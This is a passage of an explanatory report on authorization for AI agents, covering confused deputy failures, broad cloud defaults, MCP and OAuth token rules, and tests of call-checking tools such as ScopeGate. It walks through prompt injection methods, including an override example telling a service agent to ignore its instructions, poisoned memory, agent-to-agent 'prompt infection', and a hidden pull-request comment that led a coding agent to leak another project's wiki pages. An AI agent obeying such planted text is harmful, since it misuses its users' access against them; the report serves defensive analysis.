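Amazon and Google have a reasonable argument that broad default permissions are not a vulnerability. A vulnerability is usually understood as a system's failure to enforce its own rules. The policy on the AgentCore toolkit's role allowed an agent to read every memory store in the account, but AWS enforced that policy correctly, and customers could inspect and replace it. If every broad default counted as a vulnerability, vulnerability catalogues would fill up with settings that somebody considers too loose, and security teams would have more trouble finding the urgent entries.

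Vendors also have a practical reason for broad default permissions. A set-up tool has to set permissions before anyone knows exactly what the agent will do. If it grants too few, the agent fails, and a frustrated developer may then grant all of them.

This second argument does not work well for the AgentCore toolkit. The toolkit created the agent's memory store and image repository, so it could have limited the role to those. An agent that needed a second memory store could have received permission for it later. AWS narrowed the default role in the summer, which also suggests that the earlier breadth was unnecessary.

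The first argument depends on customers knowing what the default allows, but in both Unit 42 studies the vendor clarified its documentation only after the researchers' report. Companies that deployed agents before then did so without the new explanation. Even a clear list of permissions may not help much because, as Unit 42 points out, the security consequences of documented behaviour are not always obvious, as with the permission to invoke an interpreter. Google also did not let customers edit the broad scopes on Agent Engine.

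One reasonable test is therefore whether customers had fair notice of the access and a practical way to remove it. By that test, the AgentCore toolkit's role was effectively a vulnerability before AWS added its warning, and a poor default afterwards. The Ray problem fails the test more clearly, because the Viewer role's name and purpose led customers to expect the opposite of what it allowed. Google's description of this as intended behaviour is hard to accept.

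The choice of label affects how easily security teams can learn about a problem. *CVE-2026-4764* (2026), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes another flaw in Dialogflow CX. When users imported a Playbook, a missing authorization check could let someone with certain roles gain further privileges and possibly take over a project. The flaw has a critical severity score of 9.4 out of 10, and Google patched it on 15 March 2026. Because it has a CVE number, security teams can look it up and find out whether they need to act. The AgentCore toolkit's role and the XM Cyber findings could have comparable effects in a badly set up project, but a team would have to come across the research or notice a change in the documentation to learn about them.

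If documentation decides whether access is expected, a vendor can respond to a report of excessive access by describing the access more clearly instead of removing it. For example, if Microsoft had documented the Agent ID Administrator role as covering all service principals, it could have called the access that Silverfort found expected, even though that access would have been just as dangerous.

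Changing a default is better than documenting it, though it may not help existing customers. AWS previewed separate identities for agents in December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), so new agents may start with narrower access. But the starter toolkit created roles in customers' own accounts, and a role it made in 2025 can keep its broad permissions until the customer edits or deletes it.

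## Why is an AI agent easily made a confused deputy?

A narrow role limits the damage a misdirected agent can do, but it doesn't make the agent harder to misdirect. At Tymshare, the customer misdirected the compiler just by choosing a file name. An AI agent takes in much more from other people, because it reads emails, web pages and documents while deciding what to do next.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe each step of an agent's work with a short formula. Let $p$ be the user's request, $H_{t-1}$ the record of what the agent has done and seen so far, and $K_t$ its stored memory. The model $f$ then chooses the next action $x_t$:

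$$x_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, H_{t-1}, K_t)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that the model draws its action from a range of possible actions, so the same request can lead to different ones. Hardy's compiler, by contrast, always opened the file the customer named. Testing an agent a hundred times shows how it usually behaves, but it could still act differently the next time.

The other important difference is that the model receives the user's request, the record and the memory together as one context, and the record includes the text of any email or web page the agent has opened. The compiler received a file name in a place meant for file names, but a language model has no equally firm boundary between the instructions it should follow and the material it should work on.

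### Prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits this missing boundary. Someone places text in what a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the person using the agent writes the text. For example, a customer might tell a company's service agent to ignore its instructions and explain the secret pricing method. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider leaves the text in an email, document or web page for an agent to read. The outsider may have no account or permissions at the company.

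An agent can't simply ignore every instruction it finds in outside material. Siu and colleagues give the example of a recipe with an instruction to bake a dish at 350°F, which a user who asked for help with the recipe wants the agent to follow. An emailed instruction to send all customer data to a stranger also comes from outside material, but it is an attack because it does not serve the user's task. A filter that looks only at the wording will therefore block some legitimate instructions or let some harmful ones through.

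Injected instructions can also take effect later. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites research in which agents were sometimes more vulnerable to instructions planted in their memory than to direct injection, because the model treated an old entry as established fact. An agent might save a sentence from an email on Monday and act on it on Friday, during a different task.

The same paper argues that prompt injection is a failure of authorization as well as of language understanding. The harm depends on what the agent can do when it obeys the text. A clumsy message to an agent with payroll access can do much more harm than a clever one to an agent that can only look up opening hours.

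### How a request for a summary ends in a payment

Hardy's case involved a customer, a compiler and an operating system. With agents, a user often delegates authority to a main agent that plans the work, under rules set by the company that operates the agent. The main agent may hand parts of the job to subagents, which call services such as a database or a bank. Some services also supply text that can redirect the agent. For example, any stranger can send a message to an inbox that the agent has permission to read.

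*Authorization Architectures* works through an example in which a user asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox. Suppose the user is Ana, and one of the emails contains a request to make a payment.

| What happens | What the party knows | Check that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks the main agent to summarise the invoices | Ana knows she has authorised only reading | Ana may use the agent |
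| The main agent reads the email | The main agent has Ana's request and the outsider's text in one context | The main agent may read the inbox |
| The main agent passes the payment request to a finance subagent | The subagent knows what the main agent asked for, but not that Ana allowed only reading | The request comes from the company's own agent |
| The subagent calls the payment tool | The tool has an amount, an account and a credential | The credential is valid for payments |
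| The payment service moves the money | The service knows which software called it, but not what prompted the call | The caller is authentic |

Each of these checks gives a correct answer, but Ana's read-only limit existed only in the sentence she typed. Nobody turned it into a permission that the payment service could check. If the main agent had given the subagent a read-only credential, the payment would have failed even though the email had fooled the model.

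The limit can also disappear without any attacker. The main agent might shorten Ana's request to "deal with these invoices", and a diligent subagent might then pay them. Let $D_0$ be the authority Ana grants for the task, and $D_k$ the authority that the $k$-th agent in the chain can use for it. A safe chain would satisfy

$$D_0 \supseteq D_1 \supseteq D_2 \supseteq \cdots$$

so that each agent could do no more for Ana than the one before it. In the invoice example $D_0$ contains only reading, but the finance subagent uses its standing permission to pay, so $D_2$ is larger than $D_0$. Giving each agent its own identity doesn't prevent this. The payment service would know exactly which subagent had called and still have no idea what Ana had asked for.

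Companies also struggle to reconstruct such chains afterwards. *Authorization Architectures* cites a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. An investigator might find a valid payment by a known subagent but no record linking it to Ana's request for a summary.

Harmful text can pass from a subagent up to the main agent as well as down. The paper also cites a demonstration of "prompt infection", in which an injected instruction spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. A subagent that can only read web pages could therefore influence a main agent with far more authority, so an administrator can't treat the subagent as harmless just because it has few permissions.

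The problem is worse when the agents belong to different organisations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that failures can arise between agents, outside any single organisation's controls. If an outside accounting firm ran the finance subagent, Ana's company could not add a check to it, and the firm might never see Ana's original request. The two companies could agree on shared rules for passing limits along, but agents that meet on the open internet may have no such agreement.

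### Two failures that need different remedies

People use "confused deputy" for two failures of agents. In one, a user gets something that only the agent is allowed to access. In the other, an outsider's text makes the agent misuse its user's own access rights.

Siu and colleagues reserve the term for the first. Let $R$ be the set of permitted pairs, so that $(u,r) \in R$ means that user $u$ may access resource $r$. An agent $g$ becomes a confused deputy when it accesses $r$ for $u$ although

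$$(u,r) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (g,r) \in R$$

In one example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the human resources database, but the agent does, because it also does administrative work. If the agent answers, the employee has gained the agent's authority. The employee doesn't need to trick the agent, and may not know that the information is off limits.

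Siu and colleagues say the agent should act with the user's permissions in such a case. That would protect the salaries, but an agent meant to tell each employee their own salary would fail, just as a grade-keeping program fails if it runs as the student. The definition can accommodate such an agent if $R$ lists individual records instead of whole databases. Each employee can then have permission for their own record, but somebody has to maintain these finer permissions.

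Now suppose that an outsider $w$ writes text that the agent reads while working for $u$. In the second failure,

$$(w,r) \notin R, \quad (u,r) \in R \quad \text{and} \quad (g,r) \in R$$

Checking the user's permissions doesn't prevent this second kind of failure, because the user has them. The forged bank transfer in Ana's browser succeeded for the same reason. If Ana is allowed to approve payments herself, the invoice example is entirely of this kind. If she isn't, it involves both kinds of failure, and checking her permissions would at least stop the payment.

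Siu and colleagues classify the second failure as indirect prompt injection, which they define as a case where the instruction comes from a source the system has not authenticated and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. An access list does not record the user's task, so a real system has to estimate whether an action serves it, for instance by using another model.

In one example from Siu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains an instruction to pay with a particular card. They call this a violation because only the user should choose the card, even though paying serves the task. But their combined formula for security accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, so it would allow the payment. An attacker who can make a harmful action look like part of the task may therefore get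 past a check based on that formula.

### Why choosing an agent's tools is not enough

Many developers try to contain agents by choosing which tools the model can use. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) calls this capability gating, where "capability" means a tool, not the unforgeable reference that Hardy preferred. Gating works well for blocking tools that an agent never needs. But a refund agent needs a refund tool, and choosing its tools doesn't determine which refunds it may make, or for whom.

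Mellafe Zuvic examined public versions of three software packages: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. Developers use the first two to build agents and the third to connect agents to Stripe's payment services. He looked for a check that happens after the model chooses an action and before the software carries it out. By default, all three packages let developers limit the available tools, but none checked the details of each call, such as the amount or the receiving account, against a policy that blocks anything not explicitly allowed.

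LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and may check that the details have the right format. An attacker's account number has the same format as a supplier's, so a format check offers little protection. Developers who want a person to approve the action have to build that step themselves. Stripe's toolkit lets users restrict the types of action and the access key, but within those limits it forwards the amounts and customers that the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic examined only public code, so Stripe's own servers may perform further checks.

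Mellafe Zuvic then tested what happens after a model has been fooled. He connected LangChain to an imitation merchant system and supplied a fixed model output that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain made the change through its normal process. A companion test with LlamaIndex found the same gap. He does not call either result a vulnerability in the product, because the packages are designed to leave authorization to the developers who use them. That is fair, but a developer who has carefully chosen an agent's tools could easily believe they had already handled authorization.

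His proposed remedy, ScopeGate, is a program that examines each call before it takes effect. Suppose a call uses tool $n$ with details $v_k$ and, for a payment, an amount $m$. Choosing the agent's tools only tests whether $n$ belongs to the allowed set $N$. For payments, ScopeGate tests whether

$$n \in N, \quad v_k \in A_{n,k} \text{ for each restricted detail } k, \quad 0 \le m \le L_n$$

where $A_{n,k}$ is a list of approved values and $L_n$ is a spending limit. Some actions also need a key that prevents a repeated request from taking effect twice. ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a test or causes an error. The company running the agent writes the lists in advance, and the model cannot change them. Injected text can therefore change the account in a proposed payment but not the list of approved accounts.

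ScopeGate refused the payout change that LangChain had carried out. It also refused all 48 unauthorized calls in a prepared set, after Mellafe Zuvic fixed a fault that these tests had exposed in an earlier prototype. In another test, a model played the attacker for 40 rounds and was told why ScopeGate refused each call. The model made 29 unauthorized calls, nine malformed calls and two legitimate calls, and ScopeGate allowed only the legitimate ones. ScopeGate also allowed all ten calls in a separate legitimate set, but ten is too few to show how often it would block legitimate calls at a company that regularly pays new suppliers.

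These are good results for a small program, but ScopeGate checks what the agent may do, not whose request it is serving. Suppose the email in Ana's inbox came from an approved supplier and asked for a payment below the limit. ScopeGate would accept the account and the amount, and so allow a payment that Ana never requested. In Gallo's terms, the decision ignores the chain of events behind the request. ScopeGate reduces the possible loss, but the agent can still be a confused deputy within the limits it sets.

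### A hidden comment in Azure DevOps

Manifold Security disclosed the second kind of failure in a Microsoft product on 21 July 2026, according to *Invisible Ink* (2026). The product connects AI coding agents to Azure DevOps, a service for storing code and managing software projects. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent works with the permissions of the developer who runs it, which may cover many projects.

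*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that an attacker with access to only one project could hide instructions in the description of a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues review. The website did not display the hidden text, but Microsoft's software passed it to the agent with the rest of the description. In Manifold's demonstration, a developer asked an agent to review the change. The agent retrieved confidential wiki pages from another project, which the attacker could not access, and posted them on the attacker's pull request.

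Azure DevOps enforced its permissions correctly throughout. The agent was using the permissions of the developer, who was allowed to read the wiki and comment on the pull request. Limiting the agent's tools would not have been an easy fix, because code reviews ordinarily involve reading documentation and posting comments.

Microsoft had a protection called spotlighting, which marks outside material so that a model can more easily distinguish it from instructions. It had applied spotlighting to the tools that return wiki pages and information about automated builds, but not to the one that returns pull request descriptions. As with the Agent ID Administrator role, a protection used in one place was missing from a similar one. Underhill reports that Microsoft acknowledged and assessed the problem.

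Extending spotlighting to pull requests would remove the inconsistency, but Manifold's researchers note that spotlighting only makes injection harder. Restricting the agent to the project under review would have protected the wiki even if the model had followed the instructions in the hidden text. However, a developer would then have to grant more access whenever a review depended on code or documents outside that project.

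Manifold's case was a demonstration, but people were already trying similar methods. In June, Microsoft (2026) described someone who had hidden instructions for an AI model in an issue, a message that reports a problem or requests a change in a software project. Another attempt targeted a copy of a large documentation project, where an AI bot responded to every new issue and had broad tools to read files and propose changes. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to test which attacks worked.

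### Will better-trained models resist?

Some of this will probably improve with training. Developers already train models to give the operator's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's over text from third parties. *Authorization Architectures* accepts that such training makes models propose fewer unauthorized actions.

Mellafe Zuvic's tests of 27 models support this. The tests presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task and recorded whether the model attempted it. Twelve cheaper models did so in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. GPT-4o mini attempted the action every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. The tests measured attempts in a closed environment, not successful thefts. The comparison of averages has no confidence interval, some flagship models did badly, and one person designed all the scenarios.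 Newer models may well do better.

The results also depend heavily on how the attacker words the request. In a separate comparison, Mistral Large attempted the forbidden action in 2.7% of trials when the injected text was crude, but in 45.9% when the text made the action seem part of the task. An average can hide a serious weakness too. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, attempted the forbidden action in only 4% of Spanish trials in the general test. In one Spanish payment scenario it attempted an unauthorized payout ten times out of ten. (ScopeGate refused all ten.)

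A perfect score in a test doesn't establish that a model is immune. If a model resisted 50 independent attacks, its true failure rate could still be nearly 6%, using the usual 95% confidence level. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 would succeed is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

Real attempts are not independent. A company might notice the failures and block the sender, but an attacker can also learn from each failure, and a text that works on one company's agent may work on others that use the same model.

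Expecting an agent never to be fooled may be too strict, since employees also fall for fraudulent emails and companies still let them pay invoices. A small failure rate is probably acceptable for an agent that drafts replies or sorts documents, because people can correct the mistakes. The same rate is harder to accept for payments and deletions. *Authorization Architectures* therefore recommends using training as a first filter and leaving the final decision to a separate check outside the model. Nobody can test a model against every text an attacker might write, but a company can set a rule in advance that an agent may never pay an unapproved account.

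Training also cannot supply information that a model never received. In the invoice example, the finance subagent got a payment request from the company's own main agent, with no sign that Ana had asked only for a summary. Even a model that never obeyed an outsider's text could reasonably make that payment. To refuse it, the subagent or the payment service would need to receive Ana's limit with the request, in a form that the main agent could not drop or widen without detection.

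## Can OAuth and the Model Context Protocol limit an agent's authority?

OAuth, a widely used internet standard, already lets an application obtain limited access to a service with the owner's approval (Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*). If Ana lets a scheduling app read her calendar but not her email, the app probably uses OAuth. Without it, she might have to give the app her password, and the app could then do anything she could. An early draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, explains that with OAuth the app instead receives an access token with its own scope and lifetime.

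The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, has used OAuth since March 2025. Its rules now prevent some confused deputy problems, but they would stop the payment in the invoice example only under certain conditions.

### A single grant

Suppose Ana asks an assistant to summarise the invoices in a company inbox it has never used before. In OAuth's terms, Ana is the resource owner, the assistant is the client, and the email service is the resource server. A separate authorization server, often part of the company's login system, asks for Ana's consent and issues the tokens.

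*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) follows a similar request through MCP's current rules. The assistant contacts the email service without a token. The service refuses the request and returns the address of its authorization server. The assistant then opens the authorization server's page in Ana's browser, with a request that names the email service and the scope the assistant needs, such as reading messages. Ana logs in and approves. The authorization server sends a code back through the browser, and the assistant exchanges it for an access token. The assistant must also present a secret it generated for this request, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.

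The assistant then sends the token with every request. Let $\mathrm{aud}(t)$ be the audience of token $t$, $S(t)$ the actions its scope covers, and $E(t)$ its expiry time. The email service $s$ should allow action $a$ at time $\tau$ only if

$$\mathrm{aud}(t) = s, \quad a \in S(t) \quad \text{and} \quad \tau < E(t)$$

It can apply rules of its own as well.

As Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, explain, scope is usually about what the client may do, and not where. A request for several scopes at several services covers every combination. If the assistant wants to delete an email and read a payslip, and asks for one token to do both, it is asking for

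$$\{\text{read}, \text{delete}\} \times \{\text{email}, \text{payroll}\}$$

This includes deleting payroll records. The email service could also take the token it receives and use it at the payroll service. Campbell and colleagues therefore encourage clients to name only one service in each request.

Access tokens expire, but Ana may consent only once, because the authorization server can also issue a refresh token, which the assistant exchanges for new access tokens without asking her again. Dissanayaka points out that an agent may act in ways the person never specifically pictured, hundreds of calls after they consented.

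### Why MCP adopted OAuth

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as searching an inbox, and an MCP client is the part of an agent's software that calls them. According to Descope, which sells login software, early clients and servers ran together in a controlled local environment and did not need complex authorization. Once organisations began running servers remotely, they needed better protection for sensitive data. MCP's designers chose OAuth 2.1, a draft update of the OAuth standard, to build on methods that already worked.

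The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), still make authorization optional. They also exempt servers that run on the user's own computer and exchange messages directly with the client. These servers should instead get their credentials from their local environment. Such a server can have all the authority of the client that started it, much as a solitaire game that runs with all its player's permissions can read the player's email.

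Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) explains that OAuth developed around many applications using one authorization server. An MCP client may instead connect to many servers, each with a different authorization server that the client discovers while running, so it has more opportunities to send a credential to the wrong place.

### When one consent serves another client

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how an MCP server can become a confused deputy when it acts as a proxy for another company's service. Suppose a proxy lets many assistants use an accounting service. The proxy uses the same client ID with the accounting service, whichever assistant is calling.

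When Ana first approves the proxy, the accounting service may record her approval in a cookie in her browser. If an outsider can register their own client with the proxy and get Ana's browser to start a request for it, the accounting service may recognise the cookie and skip its consent page. The outsider's client then gains Ana's access to her accounts. As in cross-site request forgery, her browser has sent proof of an earlier approval with a request she didn't intend to make.

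The accounting service checks whether Ana, $u$, has approved the proxy, $p$. It doesn't check whether she has approved the client behind the proxy, $c$. If $C$ is the accounting service's record of approvals and $C_p$ is a record kept by the proxy, a safe system needs both

$$(u,p) \in C \quad \text{and} \quad (u,c) \in C_p$$

MCP's guidance therefore requires the proxy to obtain Ana's consent for each client before it contacts the accounting service. The consent page must name the client, list the access it requests, and show where the tokens will go.

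As with AWS's external ID, the protection works only if the intermediary, here the proxy, does its part correctly. The client's name can also mislead. A client may identify itself by the web address of a document that describes it, which shows who controls that address. But if the client runs on Ana's computer, the document can't prove which local program will receive the authorization code, so a malicious program may be able to pose as a legitimate one. MCP recommends that authorization servers show extra warnings in this case.

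### When a server forwards a token

The guidance also warns about token passthrough, in which an MCP server accepts a token without checking that the token was issued for that server, then forwards it to another service. Suppose the email server receives Ana's token and sends it on to a separate search service. The search service may treat the token as already checked by the email server, and its logs may attribute the request to the wrong program. If both services accept the same token, someone who takes control of one service can use the token at the other.

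Resource indicators, which Campbell and colleagues describe, bind each token to an audience, the service it is meant for. The client names the service it wants to use, the authorization server issues a token for that service, and the service rejects tokens meant for other services. If a provider serves many customers at one address, Campbell and colleagues advise including the part of the address that identifies the customer in the audience, so that one customer's token won't work on another customer's data.

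Restricting a token to one MCP server requires cooperation from the client, the authorization server and the MCP server. MCP requires clients to name the server the token is for, but its *Authorization Security Considerations* states that this binds the token only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". If the authorization server ignores the name, the MCP server has to confirm in some other way that the token is meant for it, or reject the token. A developer may be tempted to skip this check to get the connection working.

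MCP bans forwarding a token even when it was correctly issued to the server that received it. A server that needs another service must obtain a separate token for it. This keeps Ana's token from spreading. But if the email server gets a token in its own name with access to every employee's messages, that token doesn't identify Ana to the search service. The email server then has to make sure she sees only her own messages, as the grade-keeping program had to do for each student.

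### Can a token identify both the user and the agent?

The email server could instead exchange Ana's token for a new one that still identifies her. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program requests this exchange from an authorization server. The program submits a subject token, which represents the person it is working for. It can also submit an actor token, which represents the party that will act for that person.

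If the program submits both a subject token and an actor token, the authorization server can issue a token that records a delegation, with Ana as the subject and the program as the actor. If it submits only a subject token, the resulting token lets the program impersonate Ana, and the receiving service can't tell them apart.

Now suppose Ana's main agent passes a payment to a finance subagent, and the authorization server records each step. The payment service might receive this token:

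| Information in the token | Value | May the service use it to decide on access? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ana | Yes |
| Current actor | Finance subagent | Yes |
| Earlier actor | Main agent | No, it is for information only |
| Audience | Payment service | Yes |
| Scope | Make payments | Yes |
| Expiry | Five minutes after issue | Yes |

An investigator could use this record to link the payment to Ana, which many organisations struggle to do. But the standard does not allow the payment service to consider earlier actors when it decides on access, so the service could not refuse the payment on the grounds that the request had passed through an agent that reads outsiders' emails.

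The standard lets the authorization server decide whether to record the delegation and whether to issue a narrower token, so each agent in a chain won't necessarily have less authority than the one before. (Macaroons, a different kind of credential, let each holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer.) The exchange also doesn't create a lasting link between the tokens. If Ana withdraws the original token, the new one may keep working until it expires. A short lifetime reduces this risk, and the token in Jones and colleagues' main example lasts only one minute.

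Developers have also lacked a common way to record agents' work. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent format across several kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the existing token exchange standard has no shared rules for preserving and checking a chain of actors across successive exchanges, and proposes six formats for the chain. Both are drafts, so developers can't yet assume that other companies' systems will support them.

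### How MCP's rules have changed

Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, lists five versions of the specification, and the official documents add more detail.

| Version | Main authorization changes |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization framework |
| March 2025 | Framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | MCP servers become resource servers; clients must name the server that will use each token |
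| November 2025 | Clients can ask for more access as they need it; published documents become a recommended way to identify clients |
| July 2026 | Clients must check the identity of the authorization server when it is included in a response; automatic client registration is deprecated |

Parecki (2025), an editor in the IETF's OAuth working group, explained that the June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) no longer required MCP servers to issue tokens or authenticate users. A separate authorization server does both, so a company can use its existing login system. The June version also required servers to check that each token was issued for them and banned them from forwarding tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Both rules remain in the July 2026 version. Later changes have mostly concerned how clients identify themselves, obtain more access, and tell authorization servers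 apart.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists support for asking for access gradually. A client can start with a narrow scope, and if a server refuses an action, it can tell the client which further scope it needs. The client then returns to the authorization server, which may ask the user to approve. Under the July 2026 rules, the client should request the new scopes together with those it requested before. If $S_n$ is the set of scopes in one request and $N_n$ the set that the server now requires, the next request is for

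$$S_{n+1} = S_n \cup N_n$$

This keeps the agent from losing access it still needs, but the set of scopes can only grow. An assistant that started by reading invoices and later got approval for one payment will normally ask to keep both scopes. The rules do not require it to give up the payment scope after the payment.

A client may also start with too much access. If the server does not specify which scopes a request needs, the client requests every scope the server lists as supported. Under MCP, developers should list only the minimum scopes needed for basic functions. If a developer lists every scope, clients will request full access by default, and users may approve it because they want the tool to work.

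The July 2026 version also makes it harder to trick a client into mistaking one authorization server for another. An attacker who controls one of the authorization servers a client uses may try to make the client send it a code issued by an honest one. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients must now check the authorization server's identity if the response includes it, and they cannot reuse their registration credentials with a different authorization server. But the new version only recommends that authorization servers include their identity. A client may accept a response without it if the server has never announced that it includes it. The specification's maintainers expect a later version to require it.

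In June 2025, the MCP specification recommended letting clients register automatically with authorization servers they had never used. The maintainers have now deprecated this method, which is also one of the conditions for the proxy attack. Model Context Protocol (2026) says the method still works for compatibility but will be removed in a future version. The deprecation policy allows at least twelve months before removal, so proxies will need to guard against the attack for some time.

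Dhamsania still listed the July version of the MCP specification as the latest on 15 November 2026. He warns that servers built in MCP's first year probably rely on assumptions that have since been dropped from the specification. A new rule protects users only after developers update their software.

### What remains outside the specification

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the latest version of the protocol for the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts as a home for agent standards. Tabata counts six refinements and says none introduces a fundamentally new authorization concept. Companies already know how to manage clients, credentials and authorization servers, and Tabata thinks they can extend those practices to MCP.

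Tigera also recommends adopting all six changes, but says they don't address some of the hardest problems. MCP identifies the client, so two hundred agents behind one client share an identity. Scopes don't determine whether a particular agent may make a particular call, such as a transfer above a certain amount. The server at the end of a chain of calls may see only its immediate caller, and the specification doesn't require a record of authorization decisions.

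Tigera sells a product that addresses these gaps, so it has an interest in emphasising them, but MCP's own documents support much of the criticism. The security guidance lists relying on a token's scopes without further authorization logic as a common mistake. In August, Model Context Protocol's *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026) said that authorization was "built around a person approving access in a browser", and that more callers are now agents that act for absent users or give narrower authority to subagents.

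Tabata is right that existing practices can establish which authorization server to trust. Tigera's criticism applies more to what an agent does after it receives a token. But Tigera also predicted that the specification would never close these gaps and argued that it shouldn't. The roadmap now prioritizes agent identity and delegation, with plans for token exchange and tokens that only the holder of a particular key can use. Its priorities don't include rules for individual tool calls or required audit records.

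Companies can add such rules themselves, and the July version makes this a little easier. Requests now include the tool's name where a gateway, a program that sits between clients and servers, can read it without opening the whole message. Servers can have some of the call's details included there too. A company could then apply limits like ScopeGate's before a request reaches the payment server.

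### Would OAuth have stopped the invoice payment?

Even if every program in the invoice example follows MCP's current rules, the finance subagent can obtain a token in its own name if it has its own permission to make payments. The payment service accepts the token because it has the right audience and scope and has not expired. MCP doesn't require the subagent to use authority that came from Ana.

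The payment would fail if the company removed that permission, made the subagent exchange Ana's token instead, and used an authorization server that never widens a token's scope during an exchange. Ana's token covers only reading, so the server would refuse to issue one for payments. Existing OAuth standards make this possible, but the company has to choose the policy and apply it consistently.

The agent could still ask Ana to approve a wider scope. She would then have a chance to stop the payment, but the consent page might show only that her assistant is requesting permission to make payments, without the amount, the supplier or the email that prompted the request. Ana is already working on invoices, so she might reasonably assume that the assistant needs this access and approve it.

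She may also have granted the payment scope weeks earlier because she often uses the assistant to pay bills. In that case, the token she authorised covers the outsider's payment as well as her own. The payment service would receive the same token for both, so it could not tell them apart. Dissanayaka writes that OAuth can show that a grant is valid but "does not tell you the agent should have wanted it".

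Separate tokens don't prevent this. The token for Ana's inbox may be useless at the payment service, but an instruction in an email can still persuade the agent to use its payment token. Dhamsania reports that attacks succeeded 78.3% of the time when Unit 42 connected five MCP servers to one agent. He does not describe the attacks, so we can infer little from the figure about how often this would happen in an ordinary company. Still, the result suggests that keeping credentials separate is a poor substitute for controlling how the agent uses them.

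To distinguish the two payments, the payment service would need evidence that Ana had approved this supplier and this amount. She could provide it before the agent opened the email, or confirm the details afterwards on a page the agent could not change.

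## Can existing access systems be adapted to agents?

The main advantage of adapting existing access systems is that most of the measures that could have stopped the invoice payment work within them. A company may have spent years deciding who can read its contracts or approve its payments. It also has logs of who did so, and auditors who know how to review them. A system built only for agents would start without those decisions, logs, or experienced auditors.

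A separate access system for agents would also have to match the existing one. Suppose a lawyer leaves the contracts team and an administrator removes her access to the contracts. If her AI assistant's access depends on hers, the assistant loses it too. If a separate system controls the assistant, someone has to make the same change there, and until then she can still read the contracts by asking the assistant. Config Connector had a similar gap because Kubernetes and Google Cloud each checked only part of a request.

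### Adding agents to the existing rules

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, make a detailed case for adapting existing systems. They argue that nobody can list every action an agent might take, and that designing a new access model for each kind of work is impractical. They instead propose limiting which resources an agent can reach by reusing the rules that already apply to people. Their overlay adds records about agents to an existing system without changing the rules for people.

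The overlay suits systems that store permissions as relationships, such as "Ana is a viewer of this folder". A delegation record shows who has authorised which agent and can include an expiry time or another condition. A session record shows that the agent is active, and a scope places that session in one part of the organisation, such as the engineering department. Agents can delegate to other agents, so delegation records may form a chain.

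Let $u \leadsto a$ mean that a chain of valid delegations leads from person $u$ to agent $a$, and let $W(r)$ be the agents with an active session in a scope that covers resource $r$. The agent may perform operation $o$ on $r$ only if there is some person $u$ for whom

$$(o,r) \in P(u), \quad u \leadsto a \quad \text{and} \quad a \in W(r)$$

In one of Ibrahim and Li's examples, Bob has permission to view an engineering folder and authorises an agent for one hour. The agent can open the folder while it has a session in engineering, but it loses access when the hour ends or the session leaves that scope. An ordinary service account would keep its permissions until someone removed them.

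Ibrahim and Li proved that an agent can gain access through the overlay only when all three conditions hold, and that the overlay leaves existing users' permissions unchanged. A company could therefore adopt it without reviewing its employees' access again. Both proofs assume that the company has set up the overlay correctly, and the protection fails if an agent can bypass the checkpoints that use it.

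The extra checks seem fast enough to be practical. Ibrahim and Li tested the overlay on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and on Slack, a workplace messaging service. In the largest Drive test, with 1,000 users and 500 agents, the median check took under 7 milliseconds, about 1.3 times as long as without the overlay. The mean was 2.2 times as long, so some checks slowed down much more than the typical one. They also updated records during the overlay tests but not during the baseline tests, which may explain part of the difference.

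Prompt injection is a harder test. Ibrahim and Li describe a design document with a hidden instruction to push a company's code to production. The agent that reads the document has read-only permission, so it cannot carry out the instruction. But the main agent can authorise a separate coding agent to change the code when a task requires it. If the reading agent passes the instruction along and the main agent mistakes it for part of the task, the coding agent may receive a valid delegation that traces back to the developer. Ibrahim and Li accept that their protection depends on nobody having separately delegated access to the code.

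Their formula has another weakness when people share an agent. Suppose Ana and Ben both authorise the same assistant, and only Ben may read salaries. If Ana asks the assistant for the salaries, the system looks for some person who may read them and has authorised the assistant. It finds Ben, so the request passes. Ignoring scopes, the assistant's permissions are

$$P(a) = \bigcup_{u \,\leadsto\, a} P(u)$$

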